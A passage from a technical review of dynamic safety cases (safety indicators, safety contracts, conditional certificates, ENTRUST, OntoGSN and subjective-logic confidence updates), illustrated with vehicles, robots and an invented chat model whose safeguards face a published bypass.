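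Jaradat and Punnekkat use the example of a driverless vehicle that moves goods around a factory where people also work. The hazard is that the vehicle stops detecting obstacles while moving. The assumed failure rates give a total of 7.36 × 10⁻⁸, against a limit of 10⁻⁷. They then calculate the highest failure rate each component could have while keeping the total within the limit, if everything else stayed the same.

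| Component | Assumed failures per hour | Maximum | Room for increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.41 × 10⁻¹² | About 8.5 times the assumed rate |
| Wiring from battery to control system | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 8.02 × 10⁻¹² | About 1.6 times |
| Each of two lidar sensors | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ | More than 8,000 times |

The lidar sensors have so much room because the vehicle can use one if the other fails. Engineers decide which components to monitor using such results and a measure of how much each component's failure would raise the risk. In the example, they give priority to the control system.

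A program divides the number of dangerous failures in service by the total running time of all the monitored components. It also calculates how confident engineers can be in the observed rate. If that rate reaches the maximum, the program marks the contract as broken. References in the contract lead to the affected parts of the fault tree and the GSN argument, where an assurance claim point marks the link to the fault tree. Engineers might then choose a more reliable component or add a spare.

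However, the system can exceed its limit even if every component meets its contract. Each maximum is set as if only that component could get worse, so it uses up all the spare risk. If the control system and its battery wiring both came close to their maximums, the total would be about 1.26 × 10⁻⁷, which is over the limit. To prevent this, engineers should put all the observed rates into the fault tree together and recalculate the total.

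The control system's contract is also very sensitive to chance. A single failure would break it unless the vehicles' combined operating time exceeded 33 million years. The contract in effect requires investigating the first failure, which is sensible, but the precise threshold adds little. The absolute figures need correcting too, because Jaradat and Punnekkat calculate the probabilities over a year and compare them with an hourly limit.

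Contracts suit hardware with known failure rates better than they suit the chat model. Jaradat and Punnekkat assume that failures are independent and occur at constant rates. Neither assumption holds for misuse, because users can copy a bypass from each other, which makes the rate jump. The developer could still use the contract format to keep the assumption about the bypass, the limit and the links to the argument in one record.

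### Where the data, threshold and response are kept

The approaches differ in how much they put in the argument and how much they leave to other records:

| Approach | Data | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety performance indicators | Operational records linked to a claim | In the indicator | The developer's safety management process |
| Denney and Pai | Measurements linked to the argument and accident model | In the indicator, with an exposure | People reassess the risk and decide |
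| Hawkins and Ryan Conmy | Counter-evidence for a challenge claim | In a table of triggers | Documented rebuttal, restriction or repair |
| D-Case | Monitoring node connected to live data | Agreed in-operation range | Script attached to the argument |
| Safety contracts | Failure counts linked to a contract | Maximum failure rate in the contract | Engineers revisit the fault tree and argument |

D-Case connects a measurement to an action most directly. It is a good model for simple responses that a developer can safely automate, such as alerting the responsible person or temporarily switching off a feature. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's impact assessment is better when people first have to work out what a change means. The chat model needs both, because switching off a feature can limit the damage from a bypass while people investigate, but it doesn't show whether the top claim still holds.

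### False alarms and loose thresholds

Even a well-placed threshold can be the wrong number. Suppose the chat model has 2 million conversations and an average of 8 confirmed cases of serious misuse a week. A trigger 10% above the usual rate, like the one Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use for missed pedestrians, would go off at 9 cases. If cases occur independently, their weekly number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chances of an alarm are as follows:

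| Alarm goes off at | If misuse is unchanged (average 8) | If misuse has doubled (average 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more cases | 41% of weeks | 98% of weeks |
| 15 or more cases | 1.7% of weeks | 63% of weeks |
| 21 or more cases | 0.01% of weeks | 13% of weeks |

An alarm at 9 cases would go off falsely in two weeks out of five, and staff would probably start to ignore it, like the train drivers who cancel the buzzer without thinking. An alarm at 21, the first number above the agreed limit, would hardly ever be false but would usually miss a doubling of misuse. The developer could use both 15 and 21 as thresholds. Reaching 15 would be an early warning that requires an investigation, and reaching 21 would mean that G3 fails and the developer must act on the claim.

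The developer can also reduce false alarms by waiting for more data. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* suggests a minimum evidence window, so that nobody reacts until a problem has lasted for a set time or number of observations. If the developer waited for two weeks in a row with at least 9 cases each, the chance of a false alarm in any given pair of weeks would fall to about 17%, and the chance of detecting a doubling would still be about 96%. Waiting would allow an extra week of misuse, which might be acceptable for spam but not for help with a serious attack.

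The same paper, which uses subjective logic to calculate confidence in a claim, contains an example of a threshold that is too loose. In a simulation, a car must detect traffic cones at roadworks. The claim rests on tests in which the detector found 95.66% of the cones, but the indicator records a violation only if the car misses at least half the cones in a camera frame. If the detector missed 40% of them in every frame, the indicator would never record a violation, although the detector would be performing far worse than it did in the tests.

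The indicator also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so a long drive on an empty road would increase confidence in the detector without testing it. The simulation also provides the true position of every cone, which a real car would not have. The chat model's developer has the same difficulty, because the number of confirmed cases depends on how well reviewers find them.

Thresholds can also loosen over time. Denney and colleagues propose a rule for updating them. If an event has occurred *m* times in *N* missions, its estimated probability is p = m/N, and the threshold for the next *k* missions is kp. If the event occurs more than kp times in those missions, engineers recalculate *p* with the new data to set the next threshold. For example, 2 events in 100 missions give a threshold of 2 for the next 100. If 6 events then occur, the new estimate is 8/200, and the threshold for the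 following 100 missions rises to 4.

The rule keeps the risk estimate realistic, but by itself it would loosen the limit when performance is poor. Denney and colleagues guard against this by fixing a safety target for the accident. If the estimated risk rises but stays below the target, the operator can improve the barriers or accept the risk. If it goes above the target, the operator generally has to stop. The chat model's developer should similarly keep the limit of 1 case per 100,000 conversations fixed, even if the early-warning threshold changes with experience.

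Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves with "meta-indicators". One detects when a high-level claim fails without any warning from the indicators below it, which suggests that the lower thresholds are too loose or an indicator is missing. Another detects when new violations of an indicator arrive before the safety team has finished analysing the previous ones, in which case they call for immediate emergency measures. The developer should also check whether false alarms are causing the backlog, but only after making the system safe, because a real rise in misuse would look the same at first.

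## How can an argument state the conditions under which it holds?

Engineers can write a claim's conditions in a form that software can check, and work out in advance which weaker claim would hold if a condition failed. Otherwise, when a threshold is crossed, the developer learns that a claim may have failed but not what they can still claim. For instance, when version 4.2 of the chat model replaces version 4.1, the old tests no longer support the claim about misuse, but the service might still be safe for a smaller group of users. So far, engineers have mostly used this approach for vehicles and robots, in demonstrations and simulations. It covers only conditions that someone foresaw and can measure.

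### Claims that depend on something else

A conditional claim such as "If the deployed model is version 4.1, the safeguards keep misuse below the limit" stays true after an update but no longer covers the system in use. To conclude that the safeguards keep misuse below the limit, someone has to establish that the deployed model is currently version 4.1.

If an argument records "Version 4.1" in a GSN context, software cannot identify this text as a condition that may become false, because the same symbol also holds definitions and references to documents. A GSN assumption is closer to what is needed, but it has no link to live data and no field for a weaker claim to use if the assumption fails.

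Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed writing the assumptions into the claim as part of a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

This means that requirement R follows logically from the design S and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. If an author leaves out a necessary assumption, the proof fails, which helps expose unwritten assumptions. Nobody can prove such a theorem about the chat model, because the evidence about it comes from tests and monitoring, but the developer can still list the assumptions the same way.

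Rushby expected violated assumptions to be the main cause of failure in certified software. Some would be oversights, and others would become false because the software stayed the same while its surroundings changed. Once an assumption is explicit, engineers can ask what supports it, what could make it false and what would happen then, and they can sometimes monitor it. A violated assumption may not matter in the current situation, so the response could range from logging the violation to starting a repair.

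To monitor a condition, engineers often have to add a deadline. A monitor can detect that "The feed will deliver data within 8 days" is false, but it can never do so for "The feed will deliver more data", because the data could still arrive tomorrow. Rushby makes this point about an Airbus A340 that had a fuel emergency in 2005, when commands to move fuel between tanks never reached the pumps. A monitor could have checked that the pumps ran at least once an hour, but not that they would run eventually.

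### Conditional safety certificates

Farm machinery has a similar problem with conditions that nobody can settle in advance. A farmer may connect a tractor from one manufacturer to an implement from another and let the implement control the tractor's speed and steering. There are too many combinations for the manufacturers to analyse each one, as Schneider, Trapp and colleagues explain in *WAP* (2021). They use the tractor to illustrate conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, which *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) traces to the same core idea as Rushby's proposal. A ConSert has four parts:

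- **Guarantees:** safety properties that a system offers to others if certain conditions hold.
- **Demands:** safety properties that the system needs from other systems.
- **Runtime evidence:** checks during operation that give a yes-or-no result, such as whether the temperature is within a safe range.
- **Boolean logic:** AND and OR gates that define which combinations of demands and evidence are enough for each guarantee.

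Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument by hand and issue the certificate during development. They decide whether the guarantee follows from the conditions, so the software only has to check whether the conditions hold.

*Overture*, a handbook from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes how to derive a ConSert from a GSN argument. The top goal becomes a guarantee. A solution that depends on another system becomes a demand, and a solution that engineers can only obtain during operation becomes runtime evidence. A strategy that needs all the goals below it becomes an AND gate, and one that needs only one of them becomes an OR gate.

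The chat model's GSN diagram does not show whether the monitoring feed would be enough without the test report. Choosing a gate settles this, because an AND gate means the top claim requires both, while an OR gate means either is enough. A developer who chooses the OR gate has to defend that choice before the test report expires.

When somebody connects two systems, software uses their certificates to check whether the guarantees of one could ever meet the demands of the other. During operation, it keeps checking whether they do now. Each system gathers its own evidence, receives guarantees from the others and works out which guarantees it can currently offer.

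### Two lorries in a platoon

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, applied ConSerts to a platoon, in which lorries drive close together to save fuel. A human drives the leading lorry, and software controls the speed of the one behind. The hazard is that the gap between them becomes shorter than the safe distance *d*:

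d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here *v* is the follower's speed, ρ its reaction time, *a* its maximum acceleration and *b* the minimum braking it can be relied on to achieve. The leader's speed is *w*, and its strongest possible braking is *c*. The first three terms give the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last is the leader's shortest stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

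If engineers assumed the worst possible value for every quantity, the lorries would always drive far apart and save little fuel. Reich and colleagues keep some worst-case values, such as the leader braking at 9.81 m/s², and replace others with conditions that the lorries check on the road.

| Lorry | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | Safe platooning with a short gap | Communication delay under 300 ms, reliable reading of its own speed, and leader's reported speed at most 2 km/h too high |
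| Follower | Safe platooning with a longer gap | The same, except that the leader's reported speed may be up to 4 km/h too high |
| Follower | None: no safe platooning | None |
| Leader | Reported speed at most 2 km/h too high | Wheel-speed sensors and engine-based calculation both working |
| Leader | Reported speed at most 4 km/h too high | Engine-based calculation working |
| Leader | None: no safe speed report | None |

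If the leader's wheel-speed sensors fail, the leader can guarantee a speed error of at most 4 km/h instead of 2 km/h, and the follower switches from the short gap to the longer one. If the communication delay exceeds 300 ms, the follower has no platooning guarantee left and has to bring the platoon to a safe state. Reich and colleagues give the follower this responsibility because it is the only lorry that can do this when the link is down.

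The formula shows why the middle level is worth having. If the leader reports 80 km/h, allowing for an error of 2 km/h adds about 1.2 m to the safe distance, and allowing for 4 km/h adds about 2.5 m. When a sensor fails, the lorries therefore need little more than a metre of extra gap, whereas ending the platoon would lose all the fuel savings.

The study shows how to engineer the certificates but does not measure whether they prevent accidents. The yes-or-no logic also leaves out uncertainty, so a delay of 299 ms counts the same as one of 50 ms. Reich and colleagues plan to add probabilities.

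### What SACM does in a Digital Dependability Identity

A ConSert contains the conditions but not the reasoning behind them. A Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) packages both, combining a component's guarantees and its demands on other systems with the evidence for the guarantees. Schneider and colleagues call it a "living dependability assurance case", which the manufacturer issues with the component and maintains throughout its life.

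SACM is used only at design time. Reich and colleagues write the platoon's safety argument in SACM and link its claims to the hazard analysis, fault trees and design models, providing the data link that a plain GSN diagram lacks. Each lorry then carries a reduced version, called a ConSert, with only what it needs to check its conditions and react. The ConSert's Boolean logic runs outside SACM.

If a sensor fails on the road, the lorries change their gap, but Reich and colleagues describe no step that updates the SACM argument. This is reasonable when the argument already covers the fault, since each gap is safe under its own conditions. An investigator would still need a separate log to find out which guarantee applied at the time of an accident.

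ConSerts are also not yet completely integrated into DDIs, according to Fraunhofer IESE, although its description of the process includes exporting them in the DDI format. A company that adopts DDIs should check that its tools transfer the conditions along with the argument.

### ENTRUST fills the blanks during operation

ConSerts choose between guarantees that people approved in advance. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for systems that also need new evidence whenever their settings change. Engineers start with a GSN pattern that contains blanks and fill in whatever they can verify before deployment. The system's controller fills in the rest during operation, and again after every change of settings.

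One example is an underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean with three sensors. It must meet four requirements:

- Take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 m.
- Use at most 120 joules on the sensors per 10 m.
- Among the settings that meet both requirements, choose the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy use and the inverse of speed.
- Stop if the controller does not find suitable settings within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate.

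Engineers can verify the last requirement before the mission, because stopping is possible whatever the sensors do. Evidence for the other three depends on the sensors' measurement rates, so those parts of the argument stay blank.

When a rate changes, the controller puts the new value into a mathematical model of the vehicle. It then compares 147 settings, covering each of 7 sensor combinations at 21 speeds. It discards those that break the measurement or energy requirement and selects the most economical of the rest. The calculations that justify the choice go into the blanks.

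In simulation, the vehicle started with sensors 2 and 3 switched on and a speed of 2.8 m/s. Calinescu and colleagues slowed some of the sensors and calculated what would have happened if the vehicle had kept its original settings:

| Problem | Accurate measurements per 10 m with the original settings | Settings chosen by ENTRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 slows down | 13 | Sensors 1 and 2, 3.2 m/s |
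| Sensor 2 slows down | 15 | Sensors 1 and 3, 3.1 m/s |
| Sensors 2 and 3 slow down | 7 | Sensor 1, 2.1 m/s |

In ten runs with seven changes each, the checks took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for a second example, a currency-trading system with 64 possible settings. The time grows exponentially with the size of the system, so this version of ENTRUST suits systems with up to hundreds of possible settings.

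ENTRUST stores each version of the argument with its evidence, so an auditor can see why the vehicle was using particular settings at a particular time. These records provide much of the history a notation needs. The evaluation gives weaker support for trusting the arguments, because Calinescu and colleagues did their own assessment of them, tested only simulated changes and assumed that the vehicle's basic systems worked correctly.

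For the chat model, the developer could leave a blank for "Misuse test results for the deployed version". On 1 June, the blank would be empty again, and the release process would have to fill it or return to version 4.1. ENTRUST gets its results in seconds because it calculates them from a model of a fairly simple machine, but misuse tests may take days and need human reviewers. The developer would therefore have to finish them before the release.

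### Rechecking only part of the argument

In *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues (2022) object that ENTRUST re-verifies all requirements after each change, which takes too long for systems that must reorganise quickly. They divide the safety case into modules that match the parts of the system. A basic module argues that one service, such as a distance sensor, meets a safety property, and a composed module argues that several services together meet it.

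The basic modules stay fixed during operation. When the system reorganises, software connects the composed module to the basic modules of the services now in use. It then checks whether each basic module's guarantees match the composed module's assumptions.

Mirzaei and colleagues give the example of a factory with two robots, each with three services for mapping obstacles: a distance sensor, an obstacle detector and a map generator. If one robot's distance sensor fails, it can use the other robot's. The software then replaces the failed sensor's module with the other sensor's and adds up the three failure rates again, without repeating the analysis behind each one. The paper counts 20 possible configurations by choosing any three of the six services. If every configuration needs one service of each kind, there are only 8. Engineers could prepare 8 or 20 configurations by hand, but larger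 systems can have thousands.

The saving depends on the basic modules remaining true. Mirzaei and colleagues assume that they do, because reorganising changes only the connections between services. This assumption may be wrong if a service behaves differently in its new role. For example, the other robot's sensor might be as reliable as before but have a poor view of the area that matters. A basic module should therefore state the conditions under which its guarantee holds. Mirzaei and colleagues leave such formal contracts to future work.

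They use SACM in much the same way as the platooning study. They extend the official GSN–SACM metamodel to link claims to service designs, then convert the modules into another language for the checks during operation.

### A conditional guarantee for the chat model

The chat model's developer could write the version condition as part of a ConSert with two levels of guarantee. As before, the details are invented.

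| Guarantee | Conditions, all of which must hold |
|---|---|
| **Full:** serious misuse stays below the limit among all users | The deployed model is version 4.1; the test report is in date; staff have confirmed that no published bypass works on the deployed model; the latest feed figure is at most 8 days old and within the threshold |
| **Restricted:** serious misuse stays below the limit among verified users | Only verified users have access; the latest feed figure is at most 8 days old and within the threshold |
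| **None:** the developer suspends public access | None |

The version number is runtime evidence if the developer runs the model, but a demand on the host if another company runs it. People have to check for bypasses, which ConSerts allow because runtime evidence can include manual checks.

On 10 May, the full guarantee lapses because staff have not yet tried the new bypass. The developer must then block unverified users before it can rely on the restricted guarantee. On 1 June, the version condition fails as well. If the developer returned to version 4.1 a week later, that condition would hold again, but the full guarantee would still not hold because the bypass works on that version. SACM's Mode could also record the version condition, but it would not supply the restricted claim.

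The developer has to prepare a separate argument for the restricted guarantee in advance. That argument might include evidence that verified users rarely misuse the model even when a bypass is available. Without that evidence, the fallback would rest only on a guess about which users are safe.

In July, neither guarantee holds because the feed has stopped sending data. Suspending the service over one missing figure may seem excessive, so the developer could add another level that relies on staff reviewing a sample of conversations by hand. It is better to decide this before the feed fails, when there is less pressure to keep the service running.

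A ConSert withdraws a guarantee both when a condition is false and when its truth is unknown. This is the right response in both cases, but the withdrawal alone doesn't show which one applied, so the log should include the reason. Fraunhofer IESE's software also takes a majority vote over recent readings, so that one faulty reading doesn't cause a guarantee to be withdrawn. Its performance tests used three readings. With a weekly feed, that setting would let one missing reading go unnoticed, because the two earlier readings would still form a majority.

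The list of required evidence must also be kept separate from the evidence that arrives. Otherwise, when the feed stops, the requirement for a weekly figure could disappear along with the data. *Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification* (2026) applies this principle to automated software builds.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

All these methods can miss a failure when every written condition still holds. Reich and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can hardly anticipate every relevant change to a system and its surroundings, but their certificates contain only the variants that engineers prepared. The underwater vehicle's controller monitors how often its sensors take measurements but not the sensors' accuracy. If a sensor kept its usual rate but became less accurate, ENTRUST could complete the argument with a false result.

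Some conditions are foreseeable but hard to measure. Rushby describes a Boeing 777 whose flight-data unit restarted near Perth in 2005 while two of its accelerometers were faulty. The restart program assumed that at most one accelerometer would be faulty, and the autopilot responded to essentially random data. Monitoring that assumption would have required software that could recognise a faulty accelerometer, which is not always possible. Similarly, the chat model developer's assumption covers only publicly known bypasses, because the developer has no way to check for those that users keep secret.

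Rushby's partial remedy is to record how the software behaves in tests and raise an alarm when it later behaves differently. The alarm can reveal a problem that nobody listed, but a harmless situation that the tests did not include can also trigger it. When the harmless explanation is likelier, he suggests that a log entry may be a better response than an automatic repair.

An automatic response can be dangerous. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset when their instrument displays went blank. The display system had treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself, but the reading was correct. The chat model's developer should likewise check whom suspending the service would harm, especially if people use it in emergencies.

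## What happens to a claim when its evidence expires or is contradicted?

A claim that loses its evidence becomes unsupported, but it may still be true. After the chat model's test report expires, the safeguards may work as well as they did the day before, but the developer can no longer use the report to show it. Showing that a claim is false requires evidence against it. For example, if the feed recorded 30 confirmed cases of serious misuse in a week with 2 million conversations, claim G3 would be false, because the limit for that week is 20.

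Software that updates a safety case needs rules for both expired and contradicted evidence. Under the rule in the SACM 2.4 draft, a claim can remain accepted after losing its support, while the rules of OntoGSN, the machine-readable version of GSN, can mark a claim false when it has only lost support. A third status, "not known", avoids both mistakes. Some researchers also calculate a degree of confidence in each claim, but others doubt that these numbers are reliable.

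### Reasons to deny and reasons to doubt

The philosopher John Pollock used the term "rebutting defeater" for a reason to deny a conclusion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies the idea to safety cases and contrasts rebutting defeaters with undercutting defeaters, which only give a reason to doubt the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby count both insufficient testing and tests of a previous version as undercutting defeaters.

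The same event can rebut one claim and undercut another. If the published bypass works, it rebuts assumption A1, "No publicly known bypass works". It only undercuts the top claim, G1, because misuse may stay below the limit if few people use the bypass. The new version, the silent feed and the expired report also only undercut G1.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains why a claim should not normally be marked false just because a claim below it is false. A step in an argument has the form "if these lower claims are true, the upper claim is true", so concluding that the upper claim is false because a lower one is false commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For instance, if version 4.2 failed the misuse tests, its safeguards might still keep misuse below the limit in ordinary use.

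G3 is an exception because confirmed cases are a subset of all cases. If confirmed misuse alone is above the limit, G1 is false too. A GSN arrow does not record this relationship. Bloomfield and colleagues would have the argument's author add an "exact defeater", a challenge that states the precise negation of its target, so that if the defeater is true, the target is false.

### SACM's rule and OntoGSN's rules

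The GSN standard leaves experts to judge how defeat spreads, but OMG's draft of SACM 2.4 gives a rule. An undefeated premise makes its conclusion undefeated, and an undefeated counter-argument makes its target defeated. Nothing follows from a defeated premise, so the rule avoids the fallacy of inferring that a conclusion is defeated because its premise is. But claims are undefeated by default, so a claim stays undefeated when its premises are defeated, unless someone changes its status by hand. Defeat doesn't spread through links to context either, so G1 stays undefeated even if A1, which it relies on, is defeated.

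OntoGSN has more rules. It is an ontology, a machine-readable definition of the kinds of things in a subject and how they can be related. It stores an argument as short statements that software can search, such as "G2 is supported by Sn1". To build it, Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) went through the binding text of GSN version 3 sentence by sentence and produced 468 statements and 58 rules.

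Each element can have flags for whether it is in doubt, defeated, valid or true. "Valid" here means that the reasoning is sound. Bueno Momčilović (2025) lists the rules in the ontology's online documentation, also called *OntoGSN*. The most important for changing evidence are:

- A true goal that challenges an element puts it in doubt. If the author has also developed the argument for that goal, the element is defeated.
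- A valid solution that challenges an element defeats it immediately.
- A defeated element is not valid.
- If an assumption is not valid, the goal or strategy it is attached to is not valid. If the assumption is not true, the goal or strategy is not true.
- If a solution is not true, the goal it supports is not true.
- If an element has one invalid support and one valid support, it is not valid.

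Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues explain that a false status spreads automatically but a true one does not. The one exception in the published rules is that a true solution makes the goal it supports true.

The table shows what happens to G1 if each event occurs by itself.

| Event | SACM 2.4 draft | OntoGSN | Justified status of G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published bypass works | A1 defeated, G1 undefeated | G1 not valid, or not true if the developer marks A1 as untrue | Not known |
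| Version 4.2 replaces version 4.1 | A2 defeated, G1 undefeated | G2 and S1 not valid, G1 unchanged | Not known |
| The feed is silent | G1 undefeated | G1 unchanged | Not known |
| The test report expires | G1 undefeated | G1 unchanged | Not known |

In OntoGSN, the effect of the bypass on G1 depends on whether the developer marks A1 as defeated or as false. Marking A1 as defeated makes G1 invalid, which is reasonable. A1 is also false, but marking it as false makes G1 false too, which is the fallacy that Bloomfield and colleagues describe.

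The switch to version 4.2 causes a different problem. If the developer marks A2 as untrue, one rule makes G2 untrue, but another also makes it true because the old test report is still an accurate record. If the developer marks A2 as defeated instead, G2 and the strategy above it, S1, become invalid. The change doesn't reach G1, because S1 is its only support and no rule covers an element whose only support is invalid.

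The same gap affects the silent feed. Marking Sn2 as invalid leaves G3 unchanged, even though G3 has no other support. Marking Sn2 as untrue makes G3 untrue as well, which would mean misuse had exceeded the limit.

### Searching the argument for old evidence

OntoGSN's queries are more immediately useful than its rules. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues wrote 15 questions that safety engineers, technical experts and auditors might ask, and turned them into database queries. One query lists solutions added more than 180 days ago. If the developer had added the chat model's test report on 1 March, someone who ran the query on 29 August would find it. The query would not change the status of G2.

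The query compares dates in a field called "published". In the current documentation, that field applies to whole arguments and can only be true or false, so a developer would need to add a date field for solutions.

The demonstration concerns a language model's robustness to attacks. One query finds the goals and strategies affected by a challenge called "Jailbreak", a common name for a bypass. Another adds a challenge to the goal "Attack Resistance" when someone files a new attack example. On 10 May, the second query could add the published bypass to the safety case without anyone editing the diagram.

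The "Jailbreak" query searches for that word in the text of a challenge, so it would miss a challenge that says "The published bypass works on version 4.1". *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (2024) offers an alternative, linking the claims and evidence to a separate graph of known attacks and defences so that software can follow links instead of matching words. The demonstration shows that engineers can write such queries, but it does not test them on a deployed model.

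### The "not known" status

Bloomfield and colleagues use three statuses: true, false and unsupported. Their main rules are:

- If evidence is missing, the claim that rests on it is unsupported.
- If evidence strongly contradicts a claim, that claim is false.
- An upper claim is true if all the claims it depends on are true. Otherwise, it is unsupported.
- If a challenge is true, or nobody has investigated it yet, the claim it affects is unsupported.

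These rules give the justified status for G1 after each of the four events, but the rule for evidence checks only whether the evidence is there. An expired report is still in the file, so a person, or software that checks the date, has to add the doubt that the report is too old. The same applies to the feed if last week's figure is still on file. In 2024, the group's own tool could assess claims as true or unsupported but not yet as false.

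The label "unsupported" can also cover situations that need different responses. G1 is unsupported both while the developer is trying the bypass and after the bypass has worked. The developer needs to finish the investigation in the first case and repair the safeguards or the argument in the second. Bloomfield and colleagues advise checking the status of the challenge itself to tell these cases apart.

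A status of "not known" should not reassure anyone, either. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if the claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", unsupported means the same in practice as false. A regulator who allows a service to run only while its safety case holds would therefore treat both statuses the same way.

The rules are strict enough that a single open doubt can leave the top claim unsupported. If people published new bypasses every week, G1 would almost always be unsupported. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes ranking doubts, including those that appear after deployment, so that developers investigate the most significant first.

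In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) classify each claim as true, false or uncertain. They count a claim as true or false only if the evidence points clearly one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and both its source and the method behind it are trustworthy. They also separate the lower claims from the justification for inferring the upper claim from them. If that justification holds, the upper claim takes its status from the lower claims. Otherwise, the upper claim is uncertain.

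Hafver and colleagues give the example of software that detects cracks in images. It found cracks about as well as experts who looked at the same images, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect the real structure. Nobody had settled that doubt, so the claim that the software matches a physical inspection was uncertain. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases.

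### When several pieces of evidence support one claim

Losing a piece of evidence matters more if the claim needs all of its evidence than if any one piece would be enough. The table shows the status of G1 in each case, assuming nothing else is in doubt.

| G2, from the tests | G3, from the feed | G1 if it needs both | G1 if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Not known | Not known | True |
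| Not known | True | Not known | True |
| Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| False | True | False for Hafver and colleagues, unsupported for Bloomfield and colleagues | True |

The last row shows the danger of treating either piece of evidence as enough. Relying on the feed for a while may be sensible if the test report has expired, but under the same rule G1 still counts as supported when new tests have failed, because the feed still looks good. A developer who chooses "either is enough" should therefore also record any failed test as a challenge to G1.

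SACM and OntoGSN differ on whether a claim still stands when one of its supports fails. OMG wrote the SACM rule for a single premise, so if G2 and G3 each have their own link to G1, either one is enough to keep G1 undefeated. In OntoGSN, one invalid support invalidates the element above it, even if the other support is valid. An author who wants the opposite behavior in either system has to add a rule.

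Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that almost every positive argument require all of its lower claims to hold. Their example is a system with two redundant parts, either of which can keep it safe. The argument should cover the situations where only the first part works, only the second works, and both work, rather than claim only that one or the other works. Nobody knows in advance which part will work, and the two could interfere with each other when both do.

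This advice suits a safety case that someone is about to approve, but it can be too pessimistic once the system is in operation. It would leave the 5-second claim in Kelly and McDermid's reactor example unsupported, despite the good test results. None of the three statuses means "still supported, but less strongly", which is one reason some researchers prefer numbers.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

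A single probability cannot show the difference between mixed evidence and no evidence. A developer might give a claim a probability of 0.5 because half the tests failed, or because nobody has run any tests. Subjective logic, a method for calculating with uncertain beliefs, separates these cases by dividing an opinion about a claim into three parts that add up to 1:

- belief, *b*, that the claim is true
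- disbelief, *d*, which is belief that the claim is false
- uncertainty, *u*, for whatever the evidence leaves open.

Suppose there are *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it. Adding a constant *W*, usually 2, gives a total *N* = *r* + *s* + *W*, and each part of the opinion is a share of that total:

b = r / N, d = s / N, u = W / N.

With no observations, the opinion is 0 belief, 0 disbelief and 1 uncertainty, meaning "not known". Uncertainty shrinks as data arrive. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that it shrinks more slowly when *W* is higher.

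*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* uses these opinions to update a claim while the system is running. A safety performance indicator supplies a window of observations, each of which either meets the threshold or violates it. The update is

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI),

where ω is the current opinion about the claim and ω_SPI is the opinion from the new window. The symbol ⊕ stands for fusion, which combines the old and new evidence. The symbol ⊠ stands for a challenge, which moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the belief that a violation occurred and leaves uncertainty unchanged. The challenge comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*.

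The challenge makes confidence fall immediately after a violation and recover slowly, because a violation may require quick action and a period without violations is only weak evidence of safety. Without the challenge, the method would only add up successes and failures, as ordinary Bayesian updating does.

The case study is the simulated traffic cone detector. In tests, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, so the starting opinion was about 0.956 belief, 0.043 disbelief and 0.001 uncertainty. The researchers added some uncertainty because they did not know how good the test data were, and then updated the opinion every 10 camera frames.

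Belief fell and disbelief grew in a scenario with violations, while belief rose in one without them. Some uncertainty remained in a short night drive because there was too little data. The update therefore behaved as designed, but the study did not examine whether lower confidence predicted real failures or improved decisions.

### One update for the monitoring feed

Suppose the chat model's feed has delivered 18 weekly figures, all within the limit, and the developer updates claim G3 every four weeks. In the next four weeks, three figures are within the limit and one is over it. The new window gives a belief of 1/(3 + 1 + 2), or one sixth, that the limit is violated. The simplest formula that fits the description of the challenge then moves one sixth of the belief in G3 to disbelief.

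| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The four new weeks alone | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| After fusion (21 good weeks, 1 bad) | 0.875 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| After the challenge | 0.729 | 0.188 | 0.083 |

One bad week reduces belief from 0.90 to 0.73, whereas fusion alone would have reduced it only to 0.875. Belief would then take about ten months without another violation to return to 0.90.

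The result depends heavily on the length of the window. If the developer updated the claim every week and the bad week came last, belief would end at 0.58 instead of 0.73 with the same data. The method also counts each week only as a pass or a failure, so 21 cases have the same effect as 200.

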